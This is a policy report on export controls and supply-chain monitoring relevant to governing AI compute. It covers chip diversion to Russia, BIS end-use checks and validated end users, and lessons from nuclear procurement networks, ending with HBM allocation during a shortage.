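More recent research suggests a much larger effect. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) found that Russia's high-priority imports had fallen by more than half for an extended period, and that China supplied about three-quarters of what remained. Enforcement may have improved, but the data also changed. Complete Russian customs records are no longer available, so the estimates rely on what other countries report selling to Russia, and the UAE reports nothing at this level of detail. An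 earlier edition (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) warned that this method undercounts imports, with China and Hong Kong as likely sources of the gap. The true decline is therefore probably smaller.

Even where export controls failed to stop the chips, they made them more expensive. A Bank of Finland study reported by The Moscow Times (2025) found that prices of export-controlled Chinese goods rose 87% for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, against 9% for other buyers. A Russian importer with an unchanged budget could therefore buy only a little over half as much. Risinger and Hilgenstock estimate that by 2025 Russia was paying China about four times what China's other customers paid, though they warn that such estimates depend heavily on method.

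### What four manufacturers knew

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments in *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024). Its majority staff chose these companies because their products kept appearing in Russian weapons. The staff asked for the companies' export data, compliance procedures and responses to trace requests. In a trace request, Conflict Armament Research sends a manufacturer the details of a recovered chip and asks where it went.

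| Company | Export-control checks at distributors | Response to trace requests |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Part of every distributor audit, but not every distributor each year | Answered in 3 to 4 months, with the distributor and intended user where known |
| Analog Devices | Part of every distributor audit, but not every distributor each year | No engagement with 20 requests by March 2024 |
| Intel | No routine audits | Answered 31, most after 6 months or more |
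| Texas Instruments | No routine audits | More than 100 received, no findings sent by July 2024 |

The companies had access to more information than they used. In early 2024 BIS gave each of them customs data and asked it to compare the names in the data with its own records of customers, distributors' customers and, where available, later buyers. All four found companies that might be diverting chips to Russia, and acted to end sales to them. Commercial screening services already sold similar data, and the Kyiv School of Economics had used it in a June 2023 report. After that report, banks contacted the school to ask how they could use the data, but no chip manufacturer did.

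Texas Instruments received a more specific warning in July 2023, when someone sent it the names of diverted parts and their buyers, with photographs of boxes said to be going to Russia. The information led to a customer of its largest distributor. Both companies blocked the customer, but Texas Instruments never used its contractual right to audit the distributor's export controls. Texas Instruments also sold chips on its own website to buyers who only had to tick a box saying that they were not military users. When BIS asked about one suspicious buyer, the company could provide little more than the ticked box.

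An AMD official told the staff that distributor audits were "not difficult". In the invented example, an audit would not reveal the second trading company, because the distributor never dealt with it. But an auditor could check whether the distributor had asked why a three-month-old company needed 4,000 microcontrollers.

After reviewing its controls, Analog Devices stopped selling to brokers and resellers and set up a team to look for suspicious patterns in point-of-sale and stock data. The team blocked $66 million of sales in the 2023 financial year. Even so, Bilousova and colleagues counted $269 million of the company's products among Russia's high-priority imports in ten months of 2023. Michelle Stout, who ran the company's trade compliance, told the subcommittee that "stopping diversion completely is impossible because of the ubiquity of chips", as Army Technology reported. She is surely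 right, but the customs-data exercise showed that the companies could have stopped more diversion.

### The high-priority list and the clause against re-export

In July 2023 BIS responded with a list of 38 high-priority items for companies to concentrate on. Developed with the EU, Britain and Japan, the list has since grown to 50 items. The first of its four tiers covers integrated circuits, which Russia cannot easily make for itself. Lower tiers include other electronics, bearings and machine tools.

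Each item is a six-digit customs code, so a bank or customs officer can pick out a suspicious shipment without understanding the product. But the codes are broad, and "processors and controllers", for example, covers both a $3 microcontroller and a far more powerful chip.

For nine codes, BIS also published a sample form in which the customer certifies how it will use the goods, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Best Practices to Prevent High-Priority Items From Being Diverted*. The form is guidance and is not legally required.

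The EU went further and, since March 2024, has required European companies to include a clause forbidding re-export to Russia when they sell listed goods to buyers outside the EU and a group of partner countries. The contract must provide a remedy for breach, such as termination or a penalty, and the seller must report any breach it learns of to its national authority. Under the European Commission's model clause, the buyer also agrees to do its best to stop resellers from breaking the ban.

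American re-export rules apply to later sales of the goods even without a contract. EU law has less reach over foreign buyers, so the clause fills a gap. But it directly binds only the first buyer. In the invented example, the first trading company could sign it and resell the chips to the second, and there might be no company left to sue by the time the chips were found in a missile.

The clause's effect is hard to measure. Direct exports from most coalition countries had collapsed long before it came into force, and legitimate sales to Hong Kong and Turkey are too large for trade statistics to isolate the goods sent on to Russia. The list's effect is also unclear. Risinger and colleagues found that Russia had struggled to replace its Western supplies of top-tier chips but had done much better with bearings and optical parts. The difference may only mean that top-tier chips are harder to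 find elsewhere.

Pressure on banks produced the clearest response. In December 2023 the US government gave itself the power to sanction foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. India's monthly exports of one group of listed electronics to Russia rose from at most $10 million in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024. The US Treasury reportedly warned Indian banks in July 2024, and by September exports had fallen to $7 million. The timing does not prove that the warning caused the fall, but a bank has good reason to drop a small customer if serving it could end the bank's access to dollars.

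### What has changed since the Senate inquiry

Texas Instruments began working on its trace requests in 2024, and AMD planned to check whom all its distributors were selling to. Analog Devices promised to audit every distributor each year, starting in its 2025 financial year. The Senate subcommittee's second report, published three months after its first, called the US government's own enforcement "inadequate", according to Fortune (2024).

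BIS has continued to blacklist intermediaries, including 49 companies in October 2023 for sending American chips to Russia (Export Compliance Daily, 2023), but new companies can replace them quickly. Hong Kong's government enforces only UN sanctions, and StateWatch's *Hong Kong and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) identified 55 companies there that sent Russia at least $55 million of critical goods between the start of 2024 and February 2025.

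*At least 300 companies routed $108 million in Nvidia GPUs to Russia* (Morales, 2026) describes an investigation by the Finnish broadcaster Yle into trade since the invasion. Most of the companies had exported only once. Screening names against past offenders cannot catch a company that ships only once.

Fines have been small. YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026) put American penalties for Russia-related exports since January 2025 at $5.6 million across six companies. In 2013, US regulators fined TD Bank alone $37.5 million for failing to report suspicious activity promptly. The drone contained American chips dated March 2026, so at least some chips reached the battlefield less than nine months after they were made.

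### Why high-bandwidth memory is easier to follow

Suppliers of AI components know much more about their buyers than Texas Instruments did. The three large HBM makers sell most of their output directly. SK hynix could visit each of its 14 long-term customers twice a year, but nobody could investigate 800,000 small transactions. An HBM stack also costs hundreds of dollars or more, so a memory maker can afford more checking per unit than the seller of a $3 chip.

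An AI developer's memory order would also be easier to notice than Russia's chip purchases because it would be larger. Ukraine's government estimated that Russia was making about 115 missiles a month at the end of 2023. If each contained 100 controlled chips, Russia would need 11,500 chips a month, which would fit in a few boxes. A developer that wanted 10,000 processors with eight memory stacks each would need 80,000 stacks. An unfamiliar buyer ordering that many would stand out among a memory maker's few customers, especially during a shortage.

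Direct sales do not prevent deception, since Sophgo and, reportedly, the smugglers with decoy processors were direct customers. Some HBM has passed through distributors, as in the CoAsia case. The Russian experience supports keeping distributors out of the trade, as BIS already does under its HBM licence exception.

Finished AI processors are a closer match for the Russian case, because chipmakers sell many of them through distributors and server builders. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* found Chinese companies in November 2026 offering restricted Nvidia chips to Russian buyers through Hong Kong warehouses. One company claimed to have sourced its chips in Malaysia. These were only offers, and WireScreen has a commercial interest because it sells supply-chain screening, but ordinary chips have taken the same route since 2022. Checks on memory or packaging would not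 have blocked this route, since the components were already inside a legitimate product by then.

Violations of the controls on Russia are also easier to identify than careless AI development, because a listed chip in a Russian missile is plainly in the wrong place, while a careless developer may have bought its processors lawfully. A safety regulator could still use distributors' point-of-sale data to see who was accumulating large numbers of processors, provided that chipmakers collected the data for every sale and somebody compared the records before a diversion came to light.

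## End-use checks and pre-approved customers

A distributor's sales records show who bought a chip, but only a visit can confirm that the buyer still has it. Export-control officials call such a visit an end-use check. The US programme matters most for AI components because US export law covers most advanced chips and memory.

### What happens during a check

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out some checks before it decides on a licence, to find out whether the buyer is a genuine business, and others after shipment, to confirm that the goods arrived and that the buyer is using them as declared. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, only 54 of them before shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

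The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which examined controls on Russia and Belarus, describes how end-use checks work. A BIS specialist searches shipping records, licence records and intelligence reports for risky exports and proposes which to check. The specialist asks the exporter for documents such as the licence, the invoice and pictures of the product, and notifies the buyer or its government. An export control officer, a BIS agent posted abroad, then visits the buyer, looks for the goods, collects evidence and recommends a rating, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

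A check is favourable if the buyer is complying fully. It is unfavourable if the officer finds signs of a violation, such as goods that the buyer has passed to somebody else. It is unverified if the officer can't complete it because nobody is at the address, the buyer can't produce the goods, or the host government never arranges the visit. BIS regards both unfavourable and unverified checks as unsatisfactory.

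An officer can check a random sample instead of every item. Suppose a data centre bought 10,000 AI processors and secretly sold 1,000 of them. If the officer picks 30 serial numbers at random and asks to see those processors, there is a 96% chance that at least one will be missing. The officer needs a reliable list of serial numbers, and the owner must not have time to borrow replacements. Advance notice of a visit makes borrowing easier.

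Even a perfect count would not show who was using the processors. A data centre in Malaysia could keep all 10,000 in its racks and rent them to a Chinese company over the internet. A November 2026 Bureau of Industry and Security rule requires a licence to export AI chips if the exporter knows the chips will be used to give companies from China or another embargoed country remote access to a large amount of computing power. A data centre that later starts offering such access also needs a licence, and those already offering it have 90 days from 19 November to get one. To enforce the rule, officers would have to examine rental records as well as hardware.

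### Eleven officers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* lists eleven officer positions. Beijing and Frankfurt have two each, and Hong Kong, Taipei, Singapore, New Delhi, Dubai, Istanbul and Helsinki have one each. The Singapore officer's region includes Malaysia and its many packaging plants. The Beijing office covers South Korea, which has no officer of its own.

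Officers stationed abroad did about 88% of the checks in 2025, roughly 147 each, or nearly three a week. Agents who travel from the United States do some of the rest, and so do employees of the International Trade Administration, whose main job is to promote American exports. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed firearms exports and warned that BIS could not be sure these employees were qualified and impartial.

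BIS asked Congress for 18 more officers for fiscal year 2026, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025). Congress has provided money for more officers, but a congresswoman said at a later hearing that there were still only 11, the Lokmat Times reported.

The clearest figures on failed checks come from 676 checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 that BIS linked mainly to Russia or Belarus. Of these, 38 were unfavourable and 94 unverified, or 19.5% in total. BIS cited the result as evidence that the checks work. The rate is a poor guide to exports in general because BIS chose these cases for their risk, but it suggests that officers would find more problems if they made more visits.

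BIS also failed to follow up on some of the problems it found. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reported that specialists had not opened an investigative lead for seven of the 38 unfavourable checks. They had left 15 of the 94 unverified buyers off BIS's internal watch list, and added another 19 only after the auditors asked. One company that was supposedly receiving goods in Hong Kong had no premises there and didn't respond to BIS. The officer recommended putting it on a public warning list, but nobody nominated it.

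### When a government blocks the visit

American officers can check a factory in China only if the Chinese government cooperates. In October 2022 BIS began to penalise companies whose governments did not cooperate.

A month later, Matthew Axelrod, who then ran export enforcement at BIS, described the policy in *Remarks as Prepared for Delivery* (2022). If 60 days pass without the check BIS requested, it starts the process of adding the company to its Unverified List. BIS then stops processing licences for the company until a check succeeds. Exporters can't use licence exceptions to supply it, and need a signed statement from it before they ship goods that require no licence. If another 60 days pass without a successful check, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Entity List. A committee of several government departments decides by majority vote whether to add it.

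The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) made explicit that a company could be listed for circumstances outside its control. The law firm Akin Gump calculated that a company could go from unlisted to the Entity List in just over four months, solely because its government had not cooperated (*BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*). This is harsh on the company, but a government that ignores an American request may listen to a local manufacturer that is about to lose its supplies. On the day it announced the policy, BIS put 31 Chinese organisations on the Unverified List, including Yangtze Memory Technologies, a large maker of flash memory.

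Russia did not concede. LexBlog reported that nine Russian companies were the first BIS moved to the Entity List under the policy, and BIS later moved all the other Russian companies on the Unverified List.

China had not allowed an end-use check for more than two years before BIS changed its Unverified List policy, and BIS completed over 130 there in the following year, according to Kevin Kurland, a senior BIS enforcement official (Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024)). In August 2023, BIS took 27 Chinese organisations off the list after successful checks (Caixin's *U.S. Eases Export Restrictions on 27 Chinese Entities* (2023)).

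Kurland probably overstated the contrast. On the day it announced the policy, BIS also removed nine Chinese organisations from the list because their checks had succeeded, and seven of those had been added only in February 2022. China must therefore have allowed some visits before the policy began.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) covers a longer period, with China and Hong Kong combined. Its figures are for checks BIS approved, some of which never took place.

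| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Post-shipment checks | Exports per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 10,300 |

The number of checks nearly quadrupled in 2023, then fell by more than a quarter. Of the 642 checks over the five years, 23 had not taken place by the time of the audit. Another 76 had stayed open past BIS's deadline, half of them for more than a year. BIS managers did not know about the backlog until the audit, partly because their computer system can't send reminders. BIS agreed to fix the process but objected to the auditors' conclusion that it had not done enough to enforce controls on China, arguing that checks are only one part of enforcement.

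Members of Congress have recently asked whether China is delaying checks again. David Peters, who now runs export enforcement, told a hearing that he had "not yet seen evidence" of long obstruction but agreed that year-long delays would be unreasonable.

The policy works only if companies fear the Entity List. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the previous administration granted more than 2,100 licences to supply listed companies, mostly SMIC and Huawei, while the bureau granted 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. The bureau's current leadership has a political interest in that comparison, but a listing now seems to cut a company off more completely than it did in 2022.

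### Approving the customer in advance

BIS can also vet a customer once and then let it receive goods without a separate licence for each shipment. The Validated End-User scheme works this way, and BIS later used a similar approach for its lists of approved chip designers and packaging companies.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Validated End User Program FAQs*, a validated customer can receive only the items that BIS has listed for it, sometimes only at certain plants, and may use them only for civil purposes. Exporters can't use the program to ship items controlled because of their use in missiles or crime control.

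The scheme became important for chips because Samsung and SK hynix make much of their memory in China. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and owns a flash memory plant in Dalian. American export controls introduced in 2022 threatened the supply of machines and parts to these plants. From 2023 the companies could import American equipment as validated end users, without applying for a license for each shipment.

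The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* removed validated end-user status from Samsung's and SK hynix's Chinese subsidiaries and from the Dalian plant, which was still listed under Intel's name. BIS published the rule on 2 September 2025 with 120 days' notice, and it took effect on 31 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security's order closing Validated End-User programme*. BIS called the old arrangement a loophole. It now requires licences and controls both the plants' capacity and their level of technology.

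At the end of December 2025, Reuters reported that Washington had granted Samsung and SK hynix annual licences to bring chipmaking tools into their Chinese plants during 2026, so both need new approval for 2027. The yearly licence keeps the plants running but gives BIS a regular chance to ask what they have installed and to refuse an expansion. The companies have to plan factories that will operate for decades with permission for only one year at a time.

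Validated status gives customers a reason to accept inspections and conditions, because they get quicker deliveries in return. But they have to believe the status will last. BIS presented the withdrawal as a change of policy, not as a punishment for anything Samsung or SK hynix had done. A data-centre owner who had seen that might hesitate to spend heavily on meeting the conditions of a similar safety scheme.

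The Bureau of Industry and Security has already adapted the scheme to AI. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) allowed data centres in certain countries to apply for validated status, so that exporters could send them AI chips under a general authorisation. The host government had to assure the US government that the technology would be "safe and secure" (Export Compliance Daily, 2024), which meant safe from theft and diversion. A regulator could also attach AI safety conditions to the same status, such as a duty to report very large training runs.

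The conditions BIS set in January 2026 for selling certain AI chips to China take a similar approach without creating a list of approved customers. According to the law firm Pillsbury, an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of each batch. A seller's total shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. The application must also cover the buyer's physical security and how the buyer screens its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. This leaves some of the vetting to the buyer, which knows the most about its remote users but also has the strongest reason to overstate its controls.

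### How far 1,840 checks go

The United States made more than 32 million exports of dual-use items in 2021, according to a speech published by BIS. At the 2025 rate of 1,840 checks a year, that is one check for every 17,000 exports. If BIS picked shipments to China and Hong Kong at random, at the 2024 rate of checks, a smuggler sending 100 shipments there would face a 1% chance that an officer would check any of them.

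BIS rejects this kind of comparison because most American exports are harmless or outside its authority, and because it chooses which exports to check. A fairer comparison is with licence applications. BIS processed about 30,500 of these in 2025, the equivalent of one check for every 17 applications, although one licence can cover many shipments and BIS also checks exports that needed no licence. It made only about one check before shipment for every 565 applications.

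AI processors would be easier to cover. Nvidia needs 47 million HBM stacks for 2026, enough for almost 6 million processors at eight stacks each. If all of these processors went to data centres holding 10,000 each, there would be about 590 sites. At the present pace, eight officers could make the 1,180 visits needed to check every site twice a year.

This is optimistic, because a data centre takes longer to inspect than a small trading company, and smugglers prefer small sites. But many of the largest sites are in the United States, where the export programme doesn't apply. There are few enough major sites for a safety inspectorate to visit them all.

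### What a supplier could add, and what it cannot do

A supplier could check its customers before shipment, when BIS does very little checking. Before delivering anything, a memory maker could visit each packaging plant its customers use and ask to see the production line. It could write a right of access into the contract, so it would not need diplomats to arrange a visit. If the customer refused access, the memory maker could withhold the next delivery the same day, whereas BIS's procedure takes at least 120 days to reach the Entity List.

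Some companies would neglect this, as Texas Instruments neglected its distributor audits. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive and its top lawyer on successive days, and each apparently denied being in charge of export compliance. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, concluded that Nvidia "had no real person in charge", according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say* (2026). The committee's Republican chairman raised similar concerns. If suppliers had a duty to check customers, each would therefore need to name a person responsible for the checks, and a regulator would need to repeat some of the supplier's visits.

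Only a state can search a building against the owner's will, seize goods or send people to prison. In Malaysia, only the Malaysian state can force a search, so neither Samsung nor BIS can do it. BIS investigations led to 65 criminal convictions in fiscal year 2025. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server builder Supermicro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in South-East Asia. They face up to 20 years in prison if convicted. A supplier can only stop deliveries to a dishonest customer and sue, which would do little to deter a shell company.

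Suppliers could help officers most by telling them where to look. BIS specialists search millions of shipping records largely by hand, and a senior official compared the work to "finding a needle in a haystack". Some specialists looked back 12 months and others five years. Memory makers and packaging companies could give them a much shorter list of plants whose orders did not match their output, and the serial numbers of the parts that should be there.

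## Vacuum-pump makers and the trade in nuclear technology

Some makers of nuclear-related equipment have been giving officials leads since at least the early 1990s. Their customers included countries secretly trying to enrich uranium. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, at very high speed, in a tube inside a vacuum. An enrichment plant needs thousands of these tubes, along with pumps, valves and pressure gauges, and welders and furnaces to make the parts. Most of this equipment also has ordinary uses.

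In *Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade*, Albright, Stricker and Wood (2013) counted roughly two dozen countries that had pursued or obtained nuclear weapons in the previous 50 years. Almost all had relied heavily on foreign supplies.

### What Leybold sold to Iraq

The German company Leybold was a leading maker of vacuum pumps and furnaces. According to *Creation of Leybold's Internal Compliance System* (Albright, 2002), it sold equipment in the 1970s and 1980s to nuclear programmes in Iraq, Pakistan and South Africa that were not open to international inspection.

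The best-documented sales are of three welding machines that went to Iraq in the 1980s. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries use nuclear material peacefully, linked two of them to Iraq's secret centrifuge programme. The larger of the two was still in its packaging because an embargo had held up some of its components. The third came from Leybold's American subsidiary and went to the Iraqi military.

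It is less clear how much Leybold knew. The inspectors first reported that the two welders had special attachments for holding centrifuge tubes, which would have made their purpose obvious. Leybold replied that these were standard fixtures for any cylindrical tube. Albright and Gray (1993), who visited the company, reported in *Building a Corporate Nonproliferation Ethic* that IAEA officials reviewed its evidence and called this explanation "plausible". When two officials from Iraq's weapons programme visited Leybold in November 1982 to ask about welders, they hid what they wanted them for.

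Albright's later account is more critical of Leybold. It cites an Iraqi trip report indicating that, in the mid-1980s, Leybold staff knew Iraq wanted a foundry to make uranium metal for weapons. Iraq did not buy the foundry from Leybold, and the company denied ever knowingly supplying a weapons programme. American and German investigations produced no successful prosecutions.

Government licensing was hardly more careful. The Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction* describes an exporter that applied in December 1987 for two American licences to supply Nassr, an Iraqi state enterprise that bought equipment for Scud missiles. Six months earlier, the press had reported on the exporter's part in supplying enrichment equipment for Pakistan. The Commerce and Energy Departments approved both applications within about two months without consulting the State or Defense Department.

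### How Leybold changed

Leybold lost business in Japan and the United States because of bad publicity. In October 1990 it appointed new managers under Horst Heidsieck, who dismissed some staff, including one very senior official. It set up a central export-control office in May 1991 and adopted a charter in March 1992. The new managers arrived before the Gulf War and the stricter German law that followed it, so lost sales and embarrassment probably mattered at least as much as the law.

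Under the charter, Leybold would refuse even a legal sale if it had reason to believe the customer would use the product for nuclear weapons or the missiles to carry them. The policy covered countries that did not accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear activities, or where there was doubt about the inspections.

Staff had to answer 26 questions about a customer, such as whether an intermediary was involved, whether the buyer was offering unusually good terms, and whether Leybold's engineers could see the rest of the plant. The shipping department could not release any product without the export office's signature, even to a customer in Germany. By 1993 the office had handled about 3,500 cases and turned down "many" orders, though the company gave no number.

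In 1992 Leybold applied the policy even to equipment it had already sold. It told Israel's Soreq nuclear research centre that it would no longer supply spare parts for about 100 pumps it had sold there over 20 years. German law allowed the sale of the parts, but Israel did not accept full inspections. Soreq replied that some of its pumps "may come to an abrupt and permanent end". Leybold also refused to start up a furnace it had sold to India's nuclear fuel complex for civilian use, and had to pay a substantial penalty for breaking the contract.

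The policy cost Leybold tens of millions of Deutschmarks in lost orders. Much of this account comes from the company itself, but the letters from its angry customers are good evidence that it did refuse business.

### Why refusing was not enough

After Leybold denied India one export, the same request arrived from a trading company in Bangkok. Leybold refused again, and then refused a company in Moscow. Bernhard Herkert, who ran the export office, said this had happened "more than once". Leybold noticed because it kept a database of past requests, but a competitor that received the Moscow request first would have seen only a new customer.

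Leybold's charter required it to consult the authorities about doubtful sales, a narrower duty than reporting every suspicious enquiry. The company also struggled to get information in return. Neither Germany nor the United States had a central database of front companies, and much of what they knew was classified.

Reporting does little good if nobody acts on it. Consarc, an American furnace maker, warned the US Commerce Department that Iraq might divert the company's furnaces to weapons work, but it still ran into trouble over the contract later.

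Reporting an enquiry before refusing it also gives a government more options. A company that refuses outright alerts the buyer that it needs a better cover story. If the company reports the enquiry first, officials can ask it to keep talking to the buyer while they investigate. Albright and Gray found that some companies had cooperated in such sting operations.

### How the Khan network got around suppliers

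Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led Pakistan's centrifuge programme, built a buying network in the late 1970s and later used it to sell nuclear technology to other countries. Albright and Hinderstein (2005) attribute its long success to weak export controls and to the suppliers it recruited. *Nuclear Black Markets*, testimony to the US Congress, describes Khan's accomplices as engineers he knew from university in Europe and businessmen who wanted to get rich quickly. Vetting by a company would not help if the person doing it was part of the scheme.

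Fitzpatrick told an IAEA forum in 2007 that Khan and others had used 15 procurement techniques. Pakistani embassies, particularly in Europe, sent goods home in diplomatic pouches until at least the late 1990s. Iraq's commercial attaché in Bonn advised on which suppliers might describe their products creatively enough to get an export licence.

The network also had parts made in countries with weaker export controls. For Libya, it used a company in Dubai to order centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory, whose managers said they believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. In October 2003 Western authorities intercepted a ship, the BBC China, carrying the parts to Libya. European makers of finished centrifuge parts would not have received an order to refuse, and the factory's suppliers could have reported only that a Malaysian engineering company was buying metal and machine tools.

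Libya gave up its weapons programme that December. The IAEA had picked up weak signs of the programme beforehand but had not known whether they mattered.

### What the IAEA did with companies' enquiries

The IAEA set up a unit in November 2004 to analyse nuclear trade. In 2006 it began asking countries to pass on export refusals and the suspicious enquiries their companies had received. Tarvainen (2009), who headed the unit, explained in *Unfair Trade* that this information is useful because a secret programme has to buy some of its equipment on the open market, and its attempts to buy leave traces. Tarvainen wrote that the unit had contacted about 20 countries by the end of 2007 and that several were already sending information.

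An enquiry by email, letter or phone usually shows who asked, for which product, to what specification and in what quantity, and sometimes what the buyer claimed it was for. The supplier can add whether it believed the explanation. The IAEA wanted these details even when no sale had taken place, because an unsuccessful enquiry shows what a programme still lacks. Trade statistics miss such enquiries because they cover only shipped goods.

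Suppose a German company tells the IAEA that a trading company in Bangkok has asked for 60 vacuum pumps that can withstand uranium gas. A Swiss company reports that a trading company in Dubai has asked for 150 pressure gauges. Suppose also that a typical plant uses two such pumps and five such gauges for every 100 centrifuges. Both orders would suit a plant with 3,000 centrifuges. If the two trading companies also share a phone number, the IAEA has good reason to question the country behind them. Neither supplier could have seen this connection from its own records.

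Albright, Stricker and Wood similarly recommended that governments use watch lists of key goods to spot suspicious combinations. The IAEA can also compare the enquiries with a country's declared nuclear activities. A mismatch gives inspectors a specific question to ask, though it does not prove that the country has a secret plant.

Several obstacles limited the information that reached the IAEA. Its staff proposed that the governing board ask all member countries for enquiries, refusals and information from suppliers, but the committee considering the proposal could not agree on any recommendations, and the scheme remained voluntary. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose governments coordinate nuclear export rules, told each other about refused exports but did not regularly tell the IAEA.

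Governments sometimes did not share information even with each other. In a bulletin published by ESARDA (2008), a European association for research on nuclear safeguards, the political scientist Quentin Michel reports that only 16 EU member states required exporters to apply for a licence if they merely suspected that an unlisted product would contribute to a weapons programme. A government also did not have to tell the others when it began requiring a licence for such a product. A company could therefore be tempted to ship the product through a branch in another member state.

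### What became of the reports

Enquiries were still arriving in October 2014, when *Analysis of Nuclear Relevant Information on International Procurement and Industrial Activities* (Marinova, 2014) reported that several countries were providing complete original details. *Responding to verification challenges caused by increasing nuclear-related trade* (Baute and Ardhammar, 2018) gives a count of about 90 trade-analysis reports in 2017 for the teams that assess individual countries. But those reports covered trade flows, industrial capacity and technical aid as well as attempts to buy equipment.

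Later descriptions of the work put more weight on public trade records. Mead's *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst* lists countries' declarations, trade databases, industry websites and the agency's own aid projects as sources, and does not mention company enquiries. The agency may prefer not to discuss them, since it promised the countries involved strict confidentiality. It is unclear whether the 2006 programme has ended, and none of these accounts reports that an enquiry exposed a secret plant. The case for reporting therefore rests more on reasoning than on published results.

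Britain tried having an organisation outside government collect enquiries. *Project Alpha* (2022) describes the scheme, which King's College London started in 2011 with government funding. Daniel Salisbury, who worked on it, reported in the Arms Control Association's *How the Private Sector Can Do More to Prevent Illicit Trade* (2013) that the scheme had worked with more than 300 companies and trade bodies in two years.

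Companies were often willing to share enquiries, he wrote, if they could do so cheaply and confidentially. He expected some to hesitate for fear of prosecution, even over orders they had not filled, and suggested that a neutral body could remove their names. The project closed in early 2020 when its leader, Ian Stewart, moved to another institution. A reporting scheme for AI components would need a more permanent host institution.

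Public data can replace some of this. C4ADS's *Trick of the Trade* (2020) analysed millions of trade records and found 46 organisations at high risk of buying illegally for Pakistan's nuclear programme, in addition to more than 100 that governments had already listed. But smugglers adapt to lists. Salisbury cites a US indictment of Li Fang Wei, a Chinese supplier to Iran's missile programme, that included 13 company names and eight personal aliases.

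### Would it work for AI components?

Suppliers' reports were useful in the nuclear trade because few companies made the critical parts, the orders were unusual enough to notice, and an agency could combine reports from several countries. The table compares these conditions with those in the AI supply chain.

| Condition | Centrifuge equipment | HBM | Packaging | Lithography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
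| Few makers | A few specialists for each item | Three large makers, and CXMT in China | More companies, 24 of them approved by BIS | One for EUV, three main ones for DUV |
| Unusual orders | Often clear from the specification | Clear only from the buyer or the quantity | Often clear from the design of the package | Clear for machines, less so for parts |
| Agency that combines reports | The IAEA, if countries volunteer | None for refused orders | None for refused orders | The Dutch government sees most exports |

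HBM has few makers to coordinate, but its orders are harder to judge than orders for vacuum pumps. A pump that resists uranium gas has few innocent uses, while an HBM stack is the same product whether it goes to a careful AI developer, a careless one or a smuggler, so the memory maker has to judge the buyer. If a trading company requested 5,000 bare stacks each from Micron, Samsung and SK hynix, each company might dismiss the request as a speculative enquiry from a small buyer. An agency that received reports from all three would see that the requests added up to 15,000. As competitors, the three could not safely share customer names among themselves. The agency would have to span borders, because Micron is American and the other two are South Korean.

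Packaging companies have the most to report. They are harder to coordinate because there are more of them, but a smuggler who wants expensive memory loosely attached to a cheap processor may have to ask several. Each enquiry would include a drawing, and an agency could match the drawings even if the company names differed. The quarterly foundry reports to BIS cover completed business, so they would leave out enquiries that plants turned down.

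This kind of reporting is least needed for new lithography machines, because so few companies export them that the Dutch government can follow almost every sale through licence applications. Reporting requests for parts and service is more promising. Leybold checked spare parts worth more than 5,000 Deutschmarks, and all parts for certain countries. If a plant asked ASML for a lens for a machine that ASML's records placed in another plant, the request could reveal an illegal resale.

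All of this suits an embargo better than a safety scheme, because a careless developer has no need to lie to a supplier. Leybold could ask whether a country accepted full inspections, but memory makers have no comparable test for whether an AI developer is safe. Reports would help safety mainly if large owners of processors had to declare their holdings, so that an agency could compare the orders with the declarations, as the IAEA does.

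A shortage would make suspicious enquiries harder to identify. Memory makers are turning away honest customers because they have sold out, so a list of unfilled requests would consist mostly of ordinary companies. Reports would have to state why the supplier refused the order, and a supplier that wanted to avoid trouble could always say it had run out.

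## How memory and packaging capacity is allocated in a shortage

On 28 October 2026, SK hynix told investors that customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could supply, and that it had in effect sold all its DRAM and HBM through 2029 (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*). The Korea Daily's *memory semiconductor LTA* (2026) reported the same of Samsung. Micron expects supply to be even tighter in 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026).

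AI data centres caused most of the shortage. HBM takes more factory space than ordinary memory of the same capacity, and the gap grows with each generation, so every extra stack leaves less room to make memory for phones and cars. New plants take years to build. With demand at twice supply, a memory maker has to turn down half of what its customers request, whatever its views on AI safety, but how it chooses which requests to fill is an open question.

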